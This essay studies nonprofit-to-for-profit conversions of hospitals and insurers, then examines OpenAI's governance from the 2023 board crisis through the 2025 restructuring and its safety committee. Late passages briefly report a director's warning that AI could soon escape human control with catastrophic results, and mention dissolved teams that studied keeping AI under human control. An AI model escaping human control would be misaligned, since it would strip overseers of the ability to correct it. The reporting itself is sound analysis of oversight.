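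A study of this size could miss moderate changes. For example, 9.5% of the converted hospitals closed their inpatient alcohol or drug unit, compared with 4% of the others, but the difference could be due to chance. Thorpe and colleagues, whose work Sloan describes, found that unpaid care fell modestly in the 1990s at nonprofits that became for-profit, from 5.3% to 4.7% of revenue, or about $400,000 per hospital. In Sloan's own figures, however, converted hospitals admitted a larger share of Medicaid and uninsured patients than before.

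The newest study, *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders* (Herpfer, Lin and Maturana, 2023), finds larger effects. It tracked 5,064 public and private nonprofit hospitals from 1991 to 2019, 509 of which converted. Some states require the attorney general or another agency to approve conversions, or require a "certificate of need" for major changes in ownership or investment. Hospitals in stricter states convert less often. If these laws affect hospitals only by discouraging conversion, researchers can use them to separate the effects of conversion from the effects of already being in trouble.

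Herpfer and colleagues used this method and found that conversion reduced emergency room spending, Medicaid patients' days in the hospital and the availability of social workers. Converted hospitals performed more surgery and charged patients more for drugs and supplies. Patient satisfaction fell, and emergency visits to neighboring nonprofit hospitals rose.

The method helps, but the size of the effects is hard to believe. A one-standard-deviation increase in the likelihood of being for-profit reduced emergency spending by an estimated $55,000 per bed, which is more than the average hospital's total of about $40,000. The researchers suggest that the laws mainly affected troubled hospitals with unusually large emergency costs. Alternatively, certificate-of-need rules may have changed services directly, since they also govern investment at hospitals that never convert.

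Herpfer told the Darden School of Business that the earlier literature contained data to confirm "whatever belief you had going in". Mistakes in the records may explain some of this disagreement between studies. When Hadley and colleagues checked 137 apparent conversions in the American Hospital Association's survey, 29 either had not happened or involved public hospitals, and another 44 had the wrong year. Such errors can hide real changes by mixing up the years before and after conversion. Herpfer and colleagues took their ownership data from the same survey.

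Herpfer and colleagues also suggest that the tax code, rather than the hospitals' boards, may have protected some services. The services that hospitals cut after conversion were ones they had needed to provide to keep their tax exemption. But converted hospitals also replaced doctors on their boards with people who had business degrees.

### Public hospitals and private equity

Selling a public hospital differs from converting a private nonprofit because the hospital also leaves the government's budget. In Thorpe's study, unpaid care at public hospitals that became for-profit fell from 5.2% to 2.7% of revenue, a much larger drop than at private nonprofits. Herpfer and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Duggan and others on hospital takeovers as further evidence that public and private hospitals behave differently. Picone and colleagues, Sloan, and Herpfer and colleagues all combined public hospitals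 with private nonprofits, so privatization may account for some of the harm they found. Hadley and colleagues studied only private nonprofits and found less harm than the other studies from that period.

Private-equity funds buy companies with investors' money, usually planning to sell them later at a profit. Most research on their health care purchases concerns nursing homes, most of which were already for-profit. This research therefore shows the effects of increased pressure for profit, and is a poor guide to what happens when a nonprofit first acquires shareholders.

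### Higher premiums where the insurer was large

Conversions of health insurers give clearer evidence on prices. Dafny (2019), in *Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For Profit?*, studied Blue Cross and Blue Shield conversions in 11 states, covering 28 local markets. She used data on employers' health plans from 1997 to 2009 to compare premiums in these markets with premiums in markets without a conversion.

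*Does it Matter if Your Health Insurer is For-Profit?* (Dafny and Ramanarayanan, 2012), an earlier version of Dafny's article, reported no significant effect on average premiums. Premiums did not rise in markets where the converting insurer had a small share, but where its share was large, premiums for employers that bought full insurance rose by about 10% more than they otherwise would have, according to estimates in the online appendix to Dafny's article. The increase grew from about 2% in the year of conversion to 13% after three or more years, while the rise in hospital deaths faded.

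In these markets, premiums rose by about 15% at the Blue Cross plans and 10% at their competitors. The competitors had not converted, so they probably raised prices because the largest insurer was no longer holding them down. Dafny found no sign that customers received better insurance. Competitors' medical spending also rose. Dafny, quoted in PNHP's *What happens when not-for-profit insurers convert to for-profit?*, takes this as a sign that for-profit insurers do more to avoid people in poor health.

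In the early 2000s, researchers Hall and Conover found no major harm from conversions in California, Georgia, Missouri and Virginia, but warned that premiums might rise where a plan had considerable market power, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Blue Cross reorganizations in N.C., N.J. prompt fears on premiums, service*.

Some of the plans in Dafny's study were mutual insurers, owned by their policyholders, when they became for-profit. A table in the appendix shows that premiums rose after those conversions. For direct conversions from nonprofit to for-profit, the table estimates a fall in premiums, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change or a small rise. The study is therefore good evidence that answering to shareholders leads a dominant insurer to charge more, but weaker evidence that nonprofit status in particular had kept premiums low.

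### Hidden quality and market power

Picone and colleagues expected for-profit owners to cut what patients cannot easily judge, such as testing and planning for care after discharge, while spending on visible things like pleasant rooms and good food. This follows from Hansmann's theory of contract failure, in which people rely on nonprofits when they cannot judge what they are buying. An owner could also raise prices openly if customers have few alternatives. If both ideas are right, most of the harm should occur where quality is hard to observe or the seller has market power.

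| Outcome | What might restrain the owner | Change after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the hospital | Outsiders can count them | None (Sloan) |
| Deaths within a year of admission | Little, since few outsiders track them | Higher for one to two years (Picone and colleagues) |
| Pneumonia complications | Little, since patients rarely know the rate | Higher (Sloan) |
| Premiums at a small insurer | Employers can switch | No increase (Dafny) |
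| Premiums at a large insurer | Little, since there are few alternatives | About 10% higher (Dafny) |

The table fits the hypothesis well, and so does the finding of no extra deaths once hospitals had to publish more about their quality. But the researchers did not design these studies as a single test, and the outcomes differ in other ways too.

The evidence on billing is less clear. Medicare cannot easily check a diagnosis, so the hypothesis predicts that converted hospitals would exaggerate diagnoses more. They apparently did for pneumonia. Sloan reports that the share of cases in the best-paid category rose by 37 percentage points at nonprofits that converted, far more than at hospitals that kept the same type of owner. But he found no similar increase in his own data on other conditions, and Picone and colleagues found no rise in what Medicare paid per stay.

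The cuts to emergency rooms and social work that Herpfer and colleagues found don't fit the hypothesis either, because anyone can see that an emergency room has shrunk. But many emergency patients bring in less than their care costs, so a for-profit hospital loses little if they notice and go elsewhere. The hypothesis may need a third condition, that harm also appears where the people affected are unprofitable to serve.

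Nonprofit status also does not reliably stop an organization from using market power, as the price increases after Sutter bought Summit showed. Dafny's results suggest, at most, that a dominant insurer uses that power more once it has shareholders.

A sale contract can protect unprofitable work if it is specific enough. Sloan describes Blumenthal and Weissman's study of three teaching hospitals that for-profit chains bought. The hospitals' sale contracts committed particular resources to teaching and charity care, unlike Mission Health's vaguer contract, and the researchers found no harm to teaching. But all three hospitals were doing well financially at the time, and the researchers warned that the hospitals' missions could change if money became short.

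## Legal power against money and staff: OpenAI from 2015 to 2025

The insurers and hospitals that converted usually did so because their own directors wanted to. OpenAI is the most direct test of whether a nonprofit's directors can use their legal power when the company's managers, staff and investors object. On November 17, 2023, the directors of its nonprofit parent fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Managers, staff and investors opposed the decision, and four days later the directors agreed to take him back, and three of the four left the board.

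### Investors with a cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a tax-exempt research charity that relied on donations. Its leaders decided that donations would not pay for enough computing power. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, and said it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and later the chief scientist, testified that money made the difference "between an ant and a cat" in the technology, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*.

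Investors and employees could share in the subsidiary's profits, but only up to a limit. For the first investors, the limit was 100 times what they had put in, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion, as TechCrunch calculated at the time. If that stake produced $3 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. Later investors negotiated their own caps. Altman apparently said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits" by then, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. At a cap of eight times, for example, a $10 million investment could return at most $80 million.

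The cap determined who would receive a vast fortune if OpenAI made one. It did little to change investors' incentives, because below the cap they gained from every extra dollar of profit, as ordinary shareholders would.

Other rules were meant to protect the mission in everyday decisions. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in it, and only directors without stakes could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements that the company's duty to its charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz) quotes a further warning from the operating agreement of a second subsidiary, in which Microsoft later invested. Investors would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", the agreement said,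 because nobody could know what role money would play after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

These rules gave investors very little legal power, but OpenAI still came to depend on its investors. Microsoft invested $13 billion over five years, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that much of this was probably credits for Microsoft's cloud computing service. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. In 2019, co-founder Greg Brockman had told Fortune that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license its technology, and would refuse any license that was contrary to the mission. By 2023, OpenAI would have found it much harder to refuse Microsoft anything important.

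### Five days in November 2023

Much of what is known about the dismissal comes from sworn testimony. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Many witnesses had something at stake. Musk owns a competing AI company, and Sutskever testified that his share of OpenAI was worth about $7 billion.

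Sutskever was also a director in 2023. He spent about a year gathering evidence that Altman had shown a "consistent pattern of lying" and had set executives against one another, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* shows that he sent a 52-page memo to the independent directors but not to the whole board, which included Altman and Brockman.

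The independent directors had their own complaints. Helen Toner testified that she learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, as Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes a more serious incident in which Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved only one. At the trial, Altman said there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not tried to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

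On Friday, November 17, the four other directors fired Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. OpenAI (2023) said they did so because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made their work harder. They appointed the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, as interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. They expected Brockman to stay at the company, but he resigned that evening. Three senior researchers also resigned, according to Tech Brew (2023).

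By Saturday, employees had a financial reason to worry. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that the deal was in doubt. Raconteur reported that Thrive, Microsoft and other investors pressed the directors to bring Altman back.

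Altman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate and demanded that the directors resign. That night they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch.

Microsoft announced on Monday that it had hired Altman and Brockman. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that within 24 hours of the firing the company had done the legal work for a subsidiary that could employ much of OpenAI's staff, The American Bazaar reports. In an open letter, OpenAI's employees threatened to move there unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman, and said Microsoft had promised them all jobs. An engineering manager said that 743 of the 770 employees had signed, according to BBC's *OpenAI staff demand board resign over Sam Altman sacking*. Sutskever, who also signed, wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

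The directors had meanwhile asked Anthropic about a merger that would put Anthropic's chief executive in charge, according to RTÉ's *Timeline*. The proposal was consistent with OpenAI's 2019 statement that it was willing to merge with an organization that shared its values to avoid a competitive race, even if investors received nothing. According to Marketing AI Institute, Sutskever testified that the talks failed because of "practical obstacles", although Toner disputes his account of the talks.

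Late on Tuesday, November 21, the two sides agreed that Altman would return. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a technology executive, Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and Adam D'Angelo, the only one of the four previous directors to stay. Sutskever, Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. In a message published by OpenAI, Altman told the staff that the company hadn't lost a single employee or customer. Heeter and Clark report in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the share sale was soon back on track and that Thrive's group expected to buy up to $1 billion of stock, possibly more.

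### Did the directors lose to force or to a bad decision?

No investor or employee had a vote on the nonprofit's board, and no court overruled it. Even after Sutskever changed sides, the other three directors had a majority and could have stayed. They may have given in because others could withdraw the people and computers the company needed. Sutskever testified that he backed Altman's return because otherwise "the company would be destroyed", according to CTech.

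In their letter, employees accused the directors of having told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission" (Neowin, *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*). The employees treated this as proof of incompetence, but it was legally reasonable, because a charity's purpose can outlive a business or even require closing it. In practice, though, the work would have continued at Microsoft, which has no nonprofit parent. Nadella testified that Microsoft would have kept its position in the technology if OpenAI had collapsed: "It all just doesn't disappear." So if the directors had held firm, they might have lost all influence over the AI they were supposed to make safe.

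The other explanation is that the directors handled a serious decision badly and lost support they could have kept. The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents for the new board. According to the summary published by OpenAI, it found that the old directors had acted hastily, without warning key stakeholders, investigating fully or giving Altman a chance to respond. It concluded that they had the authority to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development.

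Murati's testimony supports this explanation. She said Altman was at times deceptive and was "creating chaos", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She still wanted him back, because OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and the directors hadn't followed a process she could trust.

The review calls for caution because Taylor and Summers, who joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, oversaw it, and OpenAI published only a summary. Shivon Zilis, a former director who testified for Musk's side, said WilmerHale had not told the public what really happened. But the review wasn't entirely favorable to Altman, since it found that the directors had stated their reasons accurately.

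The finding about safety also matters less than it might seem, because a loss of trust was a mission problem even without a dispute over a particular product. Directors can't judge whether the company is following its mission if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, testified that a board should not accept false statements about safety reviews, even if the product turns out to be safe. He assumed that Musk's lawyers could prove such statements were made, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

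Both explanations are probably partly right. A slower process and a fuller explanation might have kept Murati and some of the staff on the directors' side. But the key stakeholders included Microsoft and Thrive, and warning them would have given them more time to organize against the decision. Better reasons also wouldn't have removed the pending share sale or Microsoft's job offers. The directors had the authority to dismiss Altman, but they hadn't found a successor whom the staff would follow.

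Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, along with three new directors from business and philanthropy. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, testified that she worried the new directors had less safety experience than the old ones. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved her team and the Superalignment team, which studied how to keep advanced AI under human control. Campbell said the mission would be difficult to achieve without such work. These teams did the work closest to the nonprofit's purpose, although companies do reorganize research for ordinary reasons, and some of the researchers could move to other jobs at OpenAI.

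### Money that depended on restructuring

Larkfield's investors could refuse to pay for a new factory unless they got board seats, but OpenAI's investors went further and attached conditions to money they had already promised. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Under the reported terms, investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not become a for-profit company within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, which could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not finish restructuring by the end of the year.

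These terms gave investors no vote, so the nonprofit's directors could still keep the old structure, but they would have had to find billions of dollars elsewhere while competitors kept spending. Investors objected to the caps on their returns, and Obsolete writes that they also reportedly balked at the nonprofit's control after the brief firing in 2023. If so, the firing, which was the board's one serious use of its power, helped create the pressure to end that control.

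How much capital the mission required is disputed. Sutskever told the court that without funding there would be "no big computer". Campbell accepted that OpenAI needed huge computing power to develop commercial products, but said the mission did not necessarily require it. The mission's wording doesn't settle the matter, because it is broad enough that a charity could pursue it either by building the most advanced AI first or by doing safety research that costs far less.

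There is also some evidence that the nonprofit bargained poorly for itself. Schizer testified that when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, the nonprofit gave up significant value without properly assessing what it received in return. OpenAI's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion, and asked whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer answered that it could have had more. The disagreement resembles the dispute over Blue Cross of California, where regulators thought the first offers were far too low even though the sums going to charity were also huge.

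### The plan of December 2024 and its reversal

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control of its for-profit business, which would become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit would receive a large number of those shares and spend the proceeds on charitable work. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) describes a plan in which the company "buys its freedom" from the nonprofit. OpenAI argued that donations and investments with capped returns could not cover the cost of developing AGI.

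Opponents included law professors, charities and former OpenAI employees. In April 2025 a group of them sent an open letter, *Not for Private Gain* (2025), to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They argued that OpenAI's charitable purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and that building AGI was only a means to that end. By this reasoning, the need for capital didn't justify the plan, because a richer company might build AGI sooner, but the nonprofit would lose its power to decide how the company developed and released it.

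As in the Larkfield example, even a fair price would not have replaced that power. Chan Loui and Horwitz made a legal version of this argument in *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification*. They wrote that a charity may legally abandon the purposes that govern its assets only in extraordinary circumstances, and they did not think such circumstances existed here. They also wanted the nonprofit to receive fair market value and become independent of OpenAI.

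In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control* (2025) quotes the company's statement that it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of both attorneys general. The attorneys general could still block the restructuring, and the funding deadlines made a long court fight expensive. The conditions that investors had set to speed up the change may therefore have given the officials more leverage.

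The attorneys general also had an advantage that the directors lacked in 2023, when employees could escape the directors' authority by moving to Microsoft. OpenAI could not escape state charity law, because its assets belonged to a charity or to companies that the charity controlled. Investors also wanted a restructured OpenAI that no state would later challenge in court.

The revised plan kept the nonprofit's control but removed the limits on investors' returns. Not for Private Gain objected that the new company's directors would no longer owe their primary duty to the mission, and that the nonprofit would have too little power over them. Axios wrote that a future board could in theory fire the company's leaders again, but that this was extremely unlikely because Altman now had much more influence over the nonprofit's board. The attorneys general negotiated further terms before letting the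 restructuring proceed in October 2025.

Later fundraising suggests that OpenAI did not need to end the nonprofit's control to attract capital. By May 2026, with the nonprofit still appointing the company's board, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Investors may have been satisfied with uncapped returns, or they may have agreed with Axios that the nonprofit was unlikely to use its power against the company again.

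### Why legal power was not enough

*Amoral Drift* calls employees and suppliers "superstakeholders" if they hold equity in an AI company and can cripple it by leaving. A young AI company cannot afford to pay scarce engineers entirely in cash, so it gives them equity. Employees on a fixed salary might prefer a cautious company, since they bear the risk of layoffs without sharing the profits. Equity gives employees a reason to favor risky, profitable strategies, and skilled AI developers can easily find another job if a strategy fails.

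Thrive's purchase valued OpenAI at about $80 billion when it closed in February 2024, up from $29 billion a year earlier. During the crisis, some outside investors considered writing their stakes down to zero. Employees who signed the letter had the same effect on the board whether they signed to protect their wealth or out of loyalty to Altman.

Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz put more weight on the directors, arguing that a carefully designed structure achieves nothing unless directors fulfil their duties to the charity's purpose. They think the directors who dismissed Altman acted responsibly if they could no longer supervise him. They also suggest that the staff's letter would have meant more if the signatories had not stood to gain from OpenAI's valuation. When OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary, it moved its employees there from the nonprofit, so hardly anyone except the independent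 directors had an interest only in the mission.

This account explains the board's isolation better than it explains the events of 2025. Aprill and her colleagues feared that state and federal regulators had too little money to intervene effectively. But in 2025 two state officials stopped the plan to end the nonprofit's control, which its own directors had not done. Public attention to OpenAI probably helped, and a less famous charity might have received less scrutiny.

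The superstakeholder theory also has a weakness, which is that financial interest doesn't reliably predict who took which side. Sutskever had a large stake in OpenAI and did more than anyone else to start the dismissal. Others may have wanted Altman back because they believed he was the best person to carry out the mission. *Amoral Drift* acknowledges that it can only speculate about what moved the people involved. One way to find out would be to compare employees who had much to gain from the share sale with those who had little, but nobody has done this.

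Fried and Reiter would question whether directors should have more power at all. In a summary reproduced on LexBlog, they describe what they consider the only precedent for self-appointed guardians who can overrule investors, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's under Unilever's ownership. They argue that those guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. On this view, it is healthy that employees and investors can resist a board that makes a mistake. One failed experiment at an ice cream company is weak evidence for AI, but the objection does apply to OpenAI, whose directors gave the public almost no way to judge whether they were right.

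However, employees are a poor safeguard against bad directors if they are also likely to resist good ones whenever a decision threatens their shares. Alliance for Justice's *OpenAI and the Pairing of Charities with For-Profit LLCs* draws a more modest lesson, that OpenAI's board failed to foresee how much power employees would have when they could leave for Microsoft. The directors could have waited longer if the 743 people who threatened to leave had needed to find separate jobs, or if Microsoft had lacked the computers and a continuing claim on the technology.

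*Amoral Drift* proposes that a company give employees more shares if it meets safety goals and fewer if its products cause harm. But people have to define and measure safety, and a board that has already drifted from its mission could set easy goals. Some harms might also appear decades later, while employees expect their shares within a few years. Another proposal is to pay staff in cash raised through special bonds, which investors would convert into shares if the company abandoned its mission. That would make drift costly for existing shareholders, but the company would have to find buyers for the bonds. OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary because it could not find enough people willing to fund its mission without a large return.

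## The OpenAI Foundation's powers since 2025 and how it has used them

OpenAI's nonprofit parent became the OpenAI Foundation in the October 2025 restructuring, a charity that owned about a quarter of the company and appointed its whole board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware set many of the restructuring's terms. Most of these terms appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement with OpenAI, and the Delaware Department of Justice published a similar list the next day. OpenAI and its critics disagree about how much these terms matter, and the documents are clear enough to settle several of the disputed points.

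### Shares, votes and vetoes

OpenAI put Microsoft's stake at roughly 27% when the restructuring closed, slightly more than the foundation's 26%. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All of them own ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to additional shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The number of additional shares increases with the price.

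The foundation's control comes from separate shares called Class N stock. While the foundation holds them, nobody else can appoint a director of the company. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to:

- change its corporate governance guidelines
- change the part of its charter that states the mission
- sell the company or a material part of its assets
- issue more Class N stock
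- create other shares that can vote for directors, with some exceptions for Class B common stock
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of Class N stock

These vetoes protect the foundation's control well, but they don't cover how the business is run. The foundation can't veto budgets, executive pay, supplier contracts or ordinary fundraising, so new investors could reduce its 26% stake without its approval, as long as their shares carry no votes for directors. It can influence such decisions only through the directors it appoints. Not For Private Gain points out that the old nonprofit controlled the business at the level of management, and calls the new arrangement a "significant downgrade".

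Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. They would struggle to do this if the foundation objected. If every share carries one vote and the foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. The foundation would then choose the replacement. But a director who expects to need shareholders' goodwill might be careful not to offend them.

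The foundation could also give up its control. Under the memorandum, its board alone decides whether to surrender the Class N stock. Surrender would presumably count as a change of control, for which the foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice. The directors would still have a duty to the mission, so they would need a reason for the surrender that served it. The boards of Blue Cross of California and the Carlsberg Foundation both found such reasons when their companies wanted capital.

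The terms also do little to limit the power of the employees and suppliers who defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. Employees still own shares and can leave. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, which makes OpenAI less dependent on one company, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Fortune (2025). A board that slowed the business down would still have to find a way to pay for those services.

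### Safety decisions

On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is part of the foundation's board. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The memorandum also calls for a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors get. A committee like this at Larkfield could order the unsafe product delayed without weighing the $80 million.

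It is unclear how far this power extends. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) complain in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the company's charter does not define "safety and security decisions". The memorandum is a little more specific, since it counts everything the SSC does in its official role and refers to the development and deployment of models. But it relies on a September 2024 board resolution for the committee's full authority, and Not For Private Gain says the resolution is not public. An outsider therefore can't tell whether, for example, selling a model to an army would need the committee's approval.

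Some decisions that affect the mission are probably outside the rule. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, so the company's directors could consider profits when deciding whether to oppose a safety law. However, OpenAI asked California's governor in 2026 to strengthen the state's AI safety law, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical one-year review by a coalition of campaigners.

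The foundation also lost its specific authority over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would have mattered most if OpenAI succeeded in building it. Before the restructuring, OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern and had excluded it from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. *Not For Private Gain* says neither is still true. The foundation now has only its general powers over directors and safety.

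The attorneys general made the company adopt the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. Few promises would cost investors more, but the commitment is not in the company's certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain argues that it would have to be there to be legally binding.

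### Eleven directors, nine of them on both boards

When the restructuring closed, seven of the foundation's eight directors, all but Kolter, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI says it wanted the overlap "to avoid fragmented governance" and to make the mission and commercial success advance together. Shared directors do know more about the business, but Danish companies did best when they shared one or two directors with their foundations, far fewer than OpenAI does.

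Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* says the foundation's directors largely defer to the chief executive, Sam Altman. Not For Private Gain says the foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors would mean little if the people holding it were loyal mainly to the company. The memorandum's main remedy is annual training, in which the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers remind directors on both boards that their duties are to the mission.

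The two attorneys general also required that, within a year, a second foundation director besides Kolter not sit on the company's board. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez, the head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, the head of the bank BNY, to the boards of both the foundation and the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said their experience would matter "as OpenAI serves more businesses and people around the world" (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). His reason concerns the business, although the foundation may also benefit from directors who understand finance.

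The second separate director, Paul Christiano, joined on September 9, seven weeks before the deadline. He helped develop a standard method of training language models while at OpenAI and left in 2021 to found the Alignment Research Center. *OpenAI Report Card* suggests that the appointment was a publicity move and calls it the bare minimum. The number of separate directors is indeed the minimum, since nine of the foundation's 11 directors now also sit on the company's board.

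Appointing Christiano went beyond the minimum the terms required. OpenAI had planned to move an existing director off the company's board, which would have met the terms without adding any expertise. Not For Private Gain had asked for a new, independent director with relevant knowledge, which Christiano is. He also joined the SSC. According to *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he said on his appointment that AI could soon escape human control with catastrophic results, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He said he joined because OpenAI could reduce the risk considerably if it tried. A board that only wanted good publicity could have found someone less critical. But Christiano and Kolter together have two of the 11 votes on the full board.

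Dismissing the chief executive has become harder. Bylaws from October 2025 require the votes of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), which cites trial documents from Musk's expert witness, David Schizer. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. With Vélez and Vince, the company has eight directors other than Altman, so six would have to vote to dismiss him, and any three could prevent it.

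The foundation can get around this rule by replacing the company's directors and letting the new ones dismiss Altman. If the foundation's board decides by simple majority, six of its 11 members would be enough, and Kolter and Christiano could be two of them. But several foundation directors might first have to remove themselves or close colleagues from the company's board. Replacing directors first would also give managers, employees and investors more time to object than in 2023, when the directors had to vote only once to dismiss Altman.

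### Directors' outside interests

Some of OpenAI's leaders have money in companies that do business with it. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally own shares in Cerebras, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Altman also has a stake of about $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion, which has been negotiating to sell power to OpenAI. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that is a business partner of OpenAI.

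The campaigners call this a pattern of self-dealing. The holdings create conflicts of interest, but they don't show that OpenAI paid too much or that these directors voted on the deals. The memorandum requires conflict-of-interest policies and a company board with a majority of independent directors, who must have no interest that "could compromise their judgment". The company's board decides who meets this standard. OpenAI describes both Taylor and D'Angelo as independent, which suggests it applies the standard generously.

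A US House committee also opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, to look closely at Altman's dealings before OpenAI lists its shares.

These interests are a different problem from the overlap between the boards, because a director who is loyal to both OpenAI's mission and its shareholders can still misjudge a supplier he partly owns.

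### What the safety committee has done

The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023, although it soon had to take him back. So Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen was already overstating the case when he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company.

The two requests for delay that Kolter described in court are the only known uses of the committee's power to delay a model. They are better evidence than the committee's written powers, because each presumably delayed a product the company wanted to sell. But it is unclear whether either request came after the October 2025 terms.

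A serious safety incident involving OpenAI's AI agents in 2026 led to an inquiry by California's attorney general. Not For Private Gain called this period the new arrangement's "most significant test yet". 凤凰网 reports that, by early September, Kolter had not commented publicly on OpenAI's recent incidents and OpenAI had not answered journalists' questions about his position. The committee also had the final say on OpenAI's Astra model, released the week before, and may or may not have demanded changes before approving the release. The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, but the memorandum does not require it to publish the committee's decisions.

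The committee can only judge what it knows about, so it depends on the company's safety staff. *OpenAI Report Card* says OpenAI has "dismantled safety teams" since the restructuring and lists four: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. OpenAI closed the first two in 2024, so at most two of the four closures came after the restructuring. The loss of the Preparedness team is still a concern because its purpose was closely connected with the committee's work. OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, also left in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). The teams' work may have moved elsewhere in the company, and Heidecke may have left for personal reasons, but these changes made it more important for the committee to have independent staff.

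Not For Private Gain warned in November 2025 that part-time directors could not oversee a company of thousands without full-time staff and outside experts. *OpenAI Report Card* claims that the memorandum requires the foundation to staff the committee properly. The memorandum has no such clause, but it does require the company to give the foundation, free of charge, the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs. If the two disagree, the foundation's board decides. So if the committee lacks staff, the foundation has not made enough use of its power to get them.

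### Did OpenAI remove safety from its mission?

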